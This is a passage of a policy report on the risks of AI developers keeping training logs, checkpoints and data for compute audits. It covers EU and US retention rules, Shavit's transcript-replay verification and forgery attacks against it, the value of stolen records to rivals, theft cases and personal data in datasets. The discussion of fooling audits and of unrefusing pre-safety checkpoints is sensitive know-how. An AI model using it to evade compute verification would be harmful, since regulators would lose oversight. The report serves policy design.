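# Retained AI training records as a security and privacy liability

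## What a training run leaves on record, and who must keep it

Developers train a large AI model by running one long calculation on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The calculation adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During the run, the software saves files containing the settings that engineers chose, measurements of how the run is going, and copies of the weights. In this report, a training record is any file that a run leaves behind.

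Engineers keep such files mostly to restart training after a crash or to find out what went wrong. More recently, the files have also become useful for checking how much computation a developer used. Legislators in Europe and several American states now impose duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computation to train. The auditor who checks a developer's claim about that amount may be a government office, a hired firm or, in proposals for treaties, inspectors from another state. Auditors have few sources of evidence other than the training records. Those records can also show a rival how the developer built the model, and some contain personal data, which European law forbids anyone to hold in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires.

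| Class of training record | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Configuration and code version | To learn what the developer set out to run: model size, batch size, learning rate, software |
| Metric logs | To follow the run step by step and see whether its progress fits the claimed size and length |
| Scheduler and power logs | To count chips and hours from a source outside the training code |
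| Data and data order | To see what went into the model, and to feed the same batches into a repeat of the run |
| Checkpoints | To repeat a stretch of training and compare the result |
| Incident notes | To account for gaps, restarts and changes of plan |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. A resumable checkpoint also holds the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm needs to continue from that point. With a resumable checkpoint, the training settings and the data used between that checkpoint and the next, an auditor can do a replay, which means re-running that part of the training to see whether it produces the next checkpoint.

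A record's evidential value is how far it lets an auditor establish that a claim is true, and it has four parts. The record must be unaltered since the software wrote it. It must be dated, because a developer could invent a log the night before an inspection and leave it unaltered. It must be complete, leaving out no part of the run and no other run. And an auditor must be able to re-check it against something more than the developer's word.

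A record can be strong evidence of one thing and useless as evidence of another. If a developer lodges its metric log with a notary every night, the log is dated and unaltered, but it still proves little about computing power, since nobody can recompute the metrics from the log alone. An auditor can re-run training from saved checkpoints and data years later, but can't tell from a folder of checkpoints whether a second folder exists. Completeness is probably the hardest property to establish, because it requires showing that something does not exist. The evidence has to come from outside the training code, from logs that account for every chip and every hour.

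### An example run and its files

The example run trains a dense model of 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The numbers come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), which gives an unusually full account of how Meta trained its largest model. Meta published that model's weights, but the example assumes a developer who keeps the weights secret.

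A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of computation. Each parameter costs about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out the correction, so the total is 6 × parameters × tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The Llama Team reports the same figure. An auditor who trusts the parameter and token counts can therefore check the claimed total with a quick calculation. The parameter count is easy to confirm from any checkpoint, but the token count is harder to verify because inspecting a finished model does not reveal how much text it was trained on.

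Scheduler logs offer a second way to estimate how much computation a training run used. The Llama Team trained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which did about 400 trillion useful operations a second in the main phase. At that rate, with all the chips in use throughout, the run takes about 67 days of pure computation, or at most 74 calendar days, since the team put effective training time above 90%. But that rate was only 41% of the chips' theoretical maximum, so an auditor with only the scheduler log could conclude only that the run used at most about 9.2 × 10^25 operations, nearly two and a half times the true figure. The auditor would need the metric logs to narrow that estimate, and records that allow some of the training to be replayed to verify those logs.

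The files vary widely in size. Weights in 16-bit form take two bytes per parameter, so a bare checkpoint of the example run is about 810 GB. A resumable checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 5.7 TB: two bytes for the working weight, four for a more precise master copy, and four each for two running averages. Spread over 16,384 chips, that is about 350 MB per chip, within the range of 1 MB to 4 GB that the Llama Team gives for its own checkpoint writes. The training data, stored as tokens at four bytes each, takes about 62 TB. Configuration files and incident notes are tiny by comparison. Meta's storage system for the run held 240 petabytes and could sustain writes of 2 TB a second, so saving one resumable checkpoint would occupy it for about three seconds. Storage alone does not prevent a developer of this size from keeping many such checkpoints.

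The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run, more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly caused by hardware. Six came from silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. If a run this size produced a metric log with no breaks, that would be suspicious, and auditors need incident notes to tell whether a gap reflects an interruption or missing records.

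The second is that the recipe changed as the run went on. The team doubled the batch size twice. It raised the share of non-English text, added more mathematics, brought in newer web pages towards the end and cut back data it had come to consider poor. It also lengthened the passages the model could take in from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, in six stages. The final pre-trained model was an average of several late checkpoints, so even an auditor who replayed the last stretch perfectly would need to know which checkpoints were averaged to reproduce it. The configuration file from the first day describes very little of this, so a duty to keep "the configuration" needs to cover every version of it.

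Power logs are the one class of record that someone other than the developer may hold. The Llama Team saw the data centre's power draw swing by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused together, for instance to write a checkpoint. A utility's meter might therefore show roughly when a run started, stopped and saved checkpoints. A developer who wanted to forge the dates of its checkpoints would have to make them match meter readings that it does not control.

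### Ten years of documents in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, to write technical documentation, keep it current and supply it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises such models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk and adds further duties. The example run used almost four times that many operations.

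Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to complete a model's documentation before the model goes on the market and to keep earlier versions until ten years after that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the contents of the standard documentation form, which include the architecture, the training method and the reasons for it, the source, type and volume of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. These are descriptions and totals, so the example run's developer would enter a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for computing power and an account of its data, but not the logs behind the figure or the 62 TB of tokens.

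Another part of the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with systemic risk. Its chairs expected it to apply to only five to 15 companies. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. These are incidents in which a model contributed to harm, so engineers' notes about failed chips don't count. But the drafters' reason for wanting records in advance also applies to training. By the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

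The Code's requirements are modest when measured against the four parts of evidential value. Signatories must protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", but this doesn't cover deliberate changes by a dishonest employee. They must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but may compile that material when the AI Office asks for it, so an auditor may receive a file put together long after the events it describes. The Safety and Security Chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from a model evaluation, and signatories have no matching duty to make the training reproducible.

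The AI Office can demand more than developers are required to keep. It can ask for any element of the documentation and for "any additional information" that it needs for its tasks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce such requests and to seek access to the models. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, and only when strictly necessary. Companies that build products on the model get the part of the documentation meant for them, normally within 14 days. If the developer of the example run still has its checkpoints when a request arrives, the AI Office could plausibly argue that they are necessary information. But deleting them a year earlier in the ordinary course of business would not breach the Code's retention clauses.

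Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive this material to keep it confidential, including trade secrets and confidential business information. It also requires authorities to delete what they have collected once they no longer need it. The developer's copy, kept for ten years, may well last longer than the regulator's.

### Five years of unredacted text in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, are nearly the same. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The example run, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is below the threshold. Developers of models above it must publish a transparency report, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

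The duty to keep records arises from redaction. A developer may redact parts of these publications to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty covers only what the developer wrote and then redacted. A developer that redacts nothing therefore has nothing to keep under this clause, and one that never wrote its token count into the document need not keep the token count. Neither clause sets a start date for the five years, though a court would presumably use the day of publication.

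Neither clause names anyone who may ask to see the unredacted text, so a state attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers. New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply when a developer fails to publish or report, makes a false statement or breaches its own framework. Failure to retain the unredacted text is not listed, although an attorney general might argue that a redacted report without its original is not a "compliant document".

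A large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it arranges another schedule. California's Office of Emergency Services receives these summaries and must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know". In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives them and must take reasonable precautions to limit access in the same way. Both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. When passing incident reports to other agencies, Californian officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, while New York's office may choose whether to consider it. New York's exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers risk assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is now in section 1422, and a requester could try to use the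 gap to obtain them.

The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The requirement covered tests of the model but not its training. The 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and put California's redaction clause in its place. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the change as easing compliance for companies that operate in several states, which it probably does. But the amendment also removed the only provision in either state's law that would have let an outsider repeat a developer's work from the records.

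Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. At present they mostly cannot, because coverage depends on a count of operations and California does not require developers to keep the records others would need to do the count.

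### The coming audits

Illinois goes further than its two predecessors by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and examines the developer's compliance with the act, known as SB 315, and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also keeps California's five-year rule for unredacted information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier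 AI*.

The audit covers compliance and controls. A competent firm could do most of it from policies, minutes, access logs and test reports, much as financial auditors do, without opening a checkpoint. But when judging whether the developer has correctly classed a model as below the threshold, the auditor must either accept the developer's arithmetic or ask for the scheduler and metric logs. Access will be sensitive, and the legislators knew it. Late amendments clarified what an audit should include and added protocols for protecting proprietary information. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* attributes these amendments to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. The bill also covers access to audit results and how long to retain them, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer's secrets can also accumulate in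 an auditor's working papers.

### What a duty to keep whole transcripts would add

The retention duties in these laws and codes cover documents about the run, not raw checkpoints or training data. Researchers who study how to prove what happened in a run ask for far more. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the clearest specification, as part of a proposal for letting governments verify compliance with rules on large-scale training, including compliance by other governments. Its central object is the training transcript, which consists of the settings needed to reproduce the run (including the random seed and the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce), the training data in the exact order of use, and a series of intermediate checkpoints. If the training algorithm keeps an optimizer state, as in the example run, the checkpoints must include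 it.

In the procedure that Shavit builds on, the auditor repeats only parts of the training run, because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. The auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training from the first of each pair on the recorded data, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the weights in the second. This distance has to fall below a small tolerance, but it will not be zero, because hardware noise makes even faithful repetitions produce different weights.

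That tolerance leaves some room for forgery, and other researchers have published attacks that got false transcripts past the original version of the check. Shavit sets a harder standard. The check should accept a true transcript with high probability, and the auditor's work should stay within a fixed budget. No forging method should succeed reliably with less than a stated amount of computing time, even if the forger knows the true transcript and is willing to use more computing time than the run itself took. It was an open problem whether any procedure could meet this standard when Shavit proposed it. If a legislator relied on the proposal to require developers to keep transcripts, those transcripts would provide strong evidence but fall well short of mathematical proof.

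The duty to keep transcripts would also extend to small training runs. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors who sample a chip ask the developer for the transcript that explains the fingerprint. Inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of weights whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the developer has to keep transcripts for every run on the sampled chips. Before its main run, the Llama Team trained a series of small models, of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, to decide how large the main model should be. No compute threshold in the statutes discussed above would cover those experiments, but under Shavit's rule inspectors could demand the full transcripts of them all.

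Shavit acknowledges that saving checkpoints slows the run, that each one takes terabytes to store, and that replaying them uses up chips. Developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%, and the history of arms control suggests that the most stringent measures can make parties less likely to comply at all. The proposal also limits what the auditor sees, since the developer would at first hand over only fingerprints of the transcript. The developer would have to keep the transcript only until the auditor has inspected it, and the worked examples aim to catch a forbidden run within 30 days. Shavit's proposal therefore requires much more detailed records than the statutes and the Code do, but possibly for only a few months rather than five or ten years. A rule that combined Shavit's level of detail with the ten-year period would oblige the example run's developer to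 guard its data and a long series of 5.7 TB checkpoints for a decade, but nobody has yet proposed such a rule.

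## What a spy or leaker learns from training logs and checkpoints

Checkpoints mostly expose the model, while logs, configurations and notes expose the training method, meaning the settings, the choice of data and what failed. A rival with a copy of the finished weights could run the model immediately and adapt it, without having to train its own. If it learned the method, it could train its own model and then build better ones.

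| Training record | What a rival gets of the model | What a rival gets of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates and batch sizes | Nothing | Settings it could often approximate from published work |
| Loss curves | Nothing | A measure of how far ahead the developer is; from many runs, a guide to sizing the next one |
| Data mixture weights | Nothing | The result of a long search |
| Notes on failed runs and restarts | Nothing | Dead ends to avoid, and fixes that worked |
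| Scheduler and power logs | Nothing | The number, size and timing of the developer's projects |
| Late checkpoints | Nearly everything | The architecture |
| Early checkpoints | A weaker model | The effect of each change of recipe |
| Optimizer state | A smooth way to continue training | The settings in force at that moment |

### Settings, curves and mixtures

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each move. If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the developer wastes computation. In the example run, the Llama Team raised the learning rate to a peak of 8 × 10^-5 over the first 8,000 steps, then lowered it to a hundredth of that over 1.2 million steps. It also doubled the batch size twice, from 4 million tokens to 16 million. A rival gains little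 by stealing these settings for a standard model, because Meta published its own and a competent team can start near published values and test nearby ones on small models. The settings matter more when the architecture is new and nobody has published anything similar.

American trade-secret law draws a similar line. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, counts proprietary training data, novel architecture choices and non-public source code as protectable, but excludes what people in the field generally know. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, adds optimization methods. A developer that labels its whole configuration file a trade secret is therefore probably claiming too much.

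A loss curve plots how badly a model predicts text as training goes on. A rival can learn from one curve roughly how efficiently the developer uses computation, but only roughly, because loss also depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens. Curves from many runs of different sizes are much more useful. The Llama Team trained small models using at most 10^22 operations each, about 1/3,800 of the main run's computation. It extrapolated from them that a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, would make the best use of the computation available for the main run. A rival with those curves could make the same extrapolation without training the small models.

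Data mixture weights are the shares of each kind of text in the training data. The Llama Team settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text. For each candidate mix, it trained several small models and used them to predict how a large model would perform. In steps of five percentage points, four categories allow 1,771 mixes, and ten categories allow about 10 million. Nobody tries them all, but a rival who learns the final mixture weights can skip the search. This saves less work if the rival's own data is different, because 25% good mathematics text doesn't have the same effect on a model as 25% poor mathematics text.

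For current models, the most valuable settings and data may come from the training done after the main run. At this stage, developers train the model on expert-written examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. These datasets are small compared with 62 TB of general text, and a rival could train its own model directly on them.

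### What the failed attempts are worth

In 2022 Meta published an unusually frank set of incident notes, the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 992 chips. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. The loss also kept diverging, meaning it shot up instead of falling. The engineers found that they could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They learned to pick that checkpoint by watching two numbers, a scaling factor that guards against rounding errors and the size of the signals in the model's last layer. Lowering the cap on each correction from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early on. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

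Such entries pair a symptom with an attempted fix and its outcome, which is about the most convenient form for a rival. No one could tell from the finished weights of OPT-175B that its makers had tried the simpler algorithm and abandoned it. Trade secret law can also protect this kind of knowledge. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, extends protection to costly research showing that a process will not work.

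Notes are even more useful alongside the data order. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its OLMo models with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Team OLMo, 2025) traces some of the sudden jumps in an earlier version's training to passages in which the same short string of tokens repeated many times. The team filtered out such passages for the later version. They could make this diagnosis because they knew which text the model was processing when each jump occurred. A thief with a developer's logs and data order could diagnose that developer's failures in the same way.

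Notes on failed runs and the results of the small experiments used to choose the data mixture would probably save a rival the most work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to experiments and unreleased models, rather than to the final training runs of models it released. If other developers spend in similar proportions, most of the money they spend developing a method buys knowledge that exists only in their records and their employees' memories.

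### What a checkpoint holds besides the weights

A thief who takes a late checkpoint has the finished model or something close to it. An earlier checkpoint saves a rival the computation already done. Someone who took the example run's resumable checkpoint at the 80% mark would save about 3 × 10^25 operations, or 54 of the 67 days of training on 16,384 chips. Checkpoints from before safety training pose an added danger because the developer has not yet trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

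Any checkpoint also shows the architecture, since the dimensions of the stored arrays give the number of layers and their width. A series of checkpoints can reveal the effects of changes made during training. If the developer raised the share of mathematics in the training data halfway through, a rival with checkpoints from shortly before and after the change could run any test on both and estimate what the change achieved, without training anything. The comparison is imperfect because the model would have improved somewhat anyway, but it takes very little compute.

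The optimizer state is less useful to a thief than its size suggests. It lets training resume smoothly, but developers routinely continue training published models without it by restarting the running averages from scratch. It does reveal some training settings. In PyTorch, the most widely used training software, the saved optimizer state normally includes the current learning rate and several related values as plain numbers. A thief with a series of resumable checkpoints can therefore recover most of the learning-rate schedule, even if the developer has secured the configuration file.

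How hard these files are to guard depends as much on their size as on their content. A log with 50 numbers for each of the example run's roughly 1.15 million steps takes about 230 MB. The bare checkpoint, at 810 GB, is some 3,500 times larger. A security team can limit and watch for outgoing transfers of hundreds of gigabytes, but a 230 MB transfer looks like ordinary work. Many engineers also need to see loss curves, while few need to copy the weights. A report by RAND, an American research institute, similarly finds that what it calls algorithmic insights, roughly the method as distinct from the weights, are harder to protect because they are spread around an organisation. It still considers the problem manageable, and lists 44 routes by which an attacker might reach the insights.

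### What thieves have taken so far

In the best-documented theft, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The files described Google's chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. The Justice Department's account of the secrets does not include training logs or checkpoints, so the case is better evidence about insiders than about the value of training records.

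A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the court sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine: $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions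 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is little comfort to anyone guarding training records, because a disorganised employee at one of the best-resourced technology companies in the world still had the files some 19 months after the first uploads.

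Lawsuits between AI companies have also involved departing employees, but they have established much less. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of using engineers it was recruiting to steal xAI's secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden's summary of the allegations, Xuechen Li uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and Jimmy Fraiture copied source code and internal materials to a personal device. The amended complaint alleged that OpenAI wanted Li's knowledge of reinforcement learning and post-training, later stages of training where xAI thought OpenAI was behind. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything confidential or knew that he might have done so. OpenAI had withdrawn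 its job offer to Li, who never worked there. xAI was still suing Li separately when the case was dismissed, and he denies wrongdoing.

An outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which relies on two anonymous insiders. Executives told staff that April but not the public or the police, believing the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Of these cases, this is the closest to a theft of incident notes. Engineers write about failed runs in chats and forums as well as in formal logs, and a developer that secures its checkpoints well may still discuss them on an ordinary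 messaging system.

Hackers breached Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor supplies AI developers with training data produced by doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts it recruits. A hacking group called TeamPCP had put malicious code into LiteLLM. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes on March 27, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Another group, Lapsus$, then offered data from Mercor for sale. According to court filings and the hackers, the stolen data totaled about 4 TB: 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and roughly 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents.

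It remains unclear what the developers lost. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have exposed the criteria Mercor's clients use to select data, their labelling instructions and their training strategies. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the exposure of this material, and *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) treated the exposure of customers' datasets and projects as unconfirmed. The published samples appeared to include internal messages and support tickets. The three categories in the hackers' inventory account for the 4 TB, but the source code or messages could still contain labelling instructions, since a full set might take up only a few megabytes.

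The customers' reactions are weak evidence of how serious the leak was. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated and continued its work with the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was discussing an investment at a valuation of $20 billion, double the previous figure, and still counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. The developers may have found that little had leaked, or they may have decided that they could not do without the data.

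Courts can also force a developer to disclose its records. In a trade-secret suit, the accuser has to prove that the defendant used the stolen material, and Beck Reed Riden argues that this may be impossible in an AI case without the defendant's training data, weights and development history. The accuser obtains these through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The more records a developer keeps, the more it may have to give a competitor's lawyers. But the same records can also help an innocent defendant. In a 2019 case between two makers of self-driving cars, WeRide won an injunction partly because its expert thought the rival could not have built its system independently in ten weeks. Dated notes from two years of its own experiments would help a developer rebut that argument.

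### Which attackers the laboratories can resist

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who go after easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by leading states' cyber services, and level 5 those services' highest-priority operations. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 5 is still largely a design goal. The first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published only in May.

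Most estimates put the leading laboratories around level 3. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, offered a personal guess that most had finished level 2 and were working towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates them as broadly equivalent to level 3. Neither estimate is based on an inspection.

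If the estimates are right, a laboratory today can probably keep its checkpoints from criminals and most insiders, but not from a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. A drafter should assume that such a state can obtain anything a statute requires the developer to keep in readable form. The estimates cover only the protection of weights. Logs and notes are probably less well protected, although RAND thinks most leading developers may already have many of the measures its lower security levels require.

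### "They keep these records anyway"

Supporters of a retention duty can reply that it adds little risk because developers already keep most of this material. For logs and notes in the first year or so after a run, this is close to correct. Ding could reach Google's files, and OpenAI's discussions were on a forum, though no retention law required either. Metric logs also cost almost nothing to store, so developers have little reason to delete them.

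It is much weaker for checkpoints and data order. If the example run's developer saved a resumable checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as Ai2 did with weights for its first OLMo models, it would have about 1,150 checkpoints, totaling 6.6 petabytes. Once the model is on the market, engineers have little reason to keep more than a handful. A duty to keep the whole series for ten years would preserve files that an ordinary clean-up would have deleted.

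The risk of a breach grows considerably the longer records are kept. If a store has, for illustration, a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over five years and 18% over ten. A second full copy held by an auditor, with the same, independent risk, raises the ten-year figure to 33%. These figures overstate the harm, because an old training recipe is worth less to a rival than a new one, but a second copy adds risk however old the records are.

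A duty to keep records also gives more people access to them. Somebody has to maintain the archive after the original team has moved on, and lawyers, compliance staff and auditors need some access to it. Counihan and colleagues advise companies to give employees only the access their work requires. That rule is harder to apply to an archive that outlives its project, because the staff who know who should have access have often left.

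A law requiring developers to keep training records would also help attackers find and use them. An outsider who breaks into a developer's network today has to find scattered logs, work out which runs mattered and guess at what is missing. Under a transcript rule like the one Shavit proposes, the outsider would know that a complete set of records exists for every covered run, what it contains and how long the developer must keep it. The set would also be in usable order, because auditors must be able to repeat the training from it without help from the engineers who did it, and a rival would need to do the same.

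A company can guard its records better in one archive than in a hundred shared folders, but only if it also clears out the folders. A rule that only requires it to retain records gives it no reason to do so. The duties now in force add little exposure, though the European form includes the reasons for the training method, which a rival would find more useful than the settings alone. The exposure would grow sharply if a law required developers to deposit raw records with an outside auditor. A firm that audited several laboratories would then hold the secrets of several competitors, as Mercor may have done, and an attacker would need to break into only one company to get them.

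## What personal data the records contain and how it can be recovered

Someone who steals training records gets personal data as well as the developer's secrets. Much training text comes from the open web, so the records include data about people who have never dealt with the developer. Nearly all of this data is in the stored training text and images, where anyone who can open the files can read it. An attacker can recover far less from checkpoints, and doing so takes skill and often luck, but deleting the text and keeping the checkpoints doesn't entirely remove the risk.

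### Text and images in plain view

In 2026 Truffle Security, which sells software that finds leaked passwords and keys, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the website where developers share most open training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets, including 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 8,594 database logins. The company tested each credential by connecting with it, then checked details such as a database's size without reading its contents. One credential gave access to 393 GB of personal data covering, by the company's estimate, 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people.

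The scan counted working credentials, not names or addresses in the datasets themselves. Many of the credentials also gave access to little of value. The database names mostly suggested tutorials and hobby projects, and the median database of the most common type held only 2.8 MB. The rate of about 29 working credentials per terabyte matches an earlier Truffle scan. TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset* reports that the earlier scan found nearly 12,000 in roughly 400 TB of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. At the same rate, the example run's 62 TB of training data would hold about 1,800. This estimate is rough because developers remove much of a web page before training on it. Owners can also cancel leaked keys, so the credentials in an archive become less dangerous over time.

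Some personal data, such as a date of birth, cannot be cancelled. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for such data in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked flagged items by eye. The sample contained images of credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children.

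The study's most careful count was of CVs and cover letters. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found an online profile or news item that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. Scaling up from those matches gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents in the full collection. Some of the documents listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

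The true number is probably higher, since the search worked mainly in English and missed people without a public profile. Software mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, and the team estimated that CommonPool's own face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. A developer that filters its data before archiving it will therefore still archive a good deal of personal data.

An archive also preserves what people have since taken down. CommonPool's makers distribute it as a list of links, and every link worked when they built it in 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample had failed. Some of the websites had closed, and in 19% of the failures the site refused access. A developer that had stored the images in 2023 would still have all of them. Hong and colleagues also describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of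 the same kind. One of its makers replied that they hosted no images and that the website hosting them was responsible, but a developer with the images in its own archive can't give that answer.

There is less evidence about users' conversations. Ayrey found a working Amazon key, tied to a Brazilian lending company, in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation was included in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and about 18 copies of it appeared in other datasets. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that found personal information in conversations with ChatGPT. The Mercor breach suggested that contractors who write training examples also leave personal data behind, but there seems to be no published count of the personal data in the examples themselves.

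### What one checkpoint gives away

If the developer of the example run deletes its 62 TB of text but keeps the checkpoints, some trace of the text remains, because training adjusted the weights to make that text more probable. Lawyers dispute whether this makes the model itself personal data. Researchers have tried three main approaches to finding out how much an attacker can recover.

An attacker can recover personal data most directly when the model has memorized it, meaning the model can reproduce the text word for word. The attacker needs only to be able to run the model. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted personal information from ChatGPT. The risk is higher for passages that appear more often in the training data.

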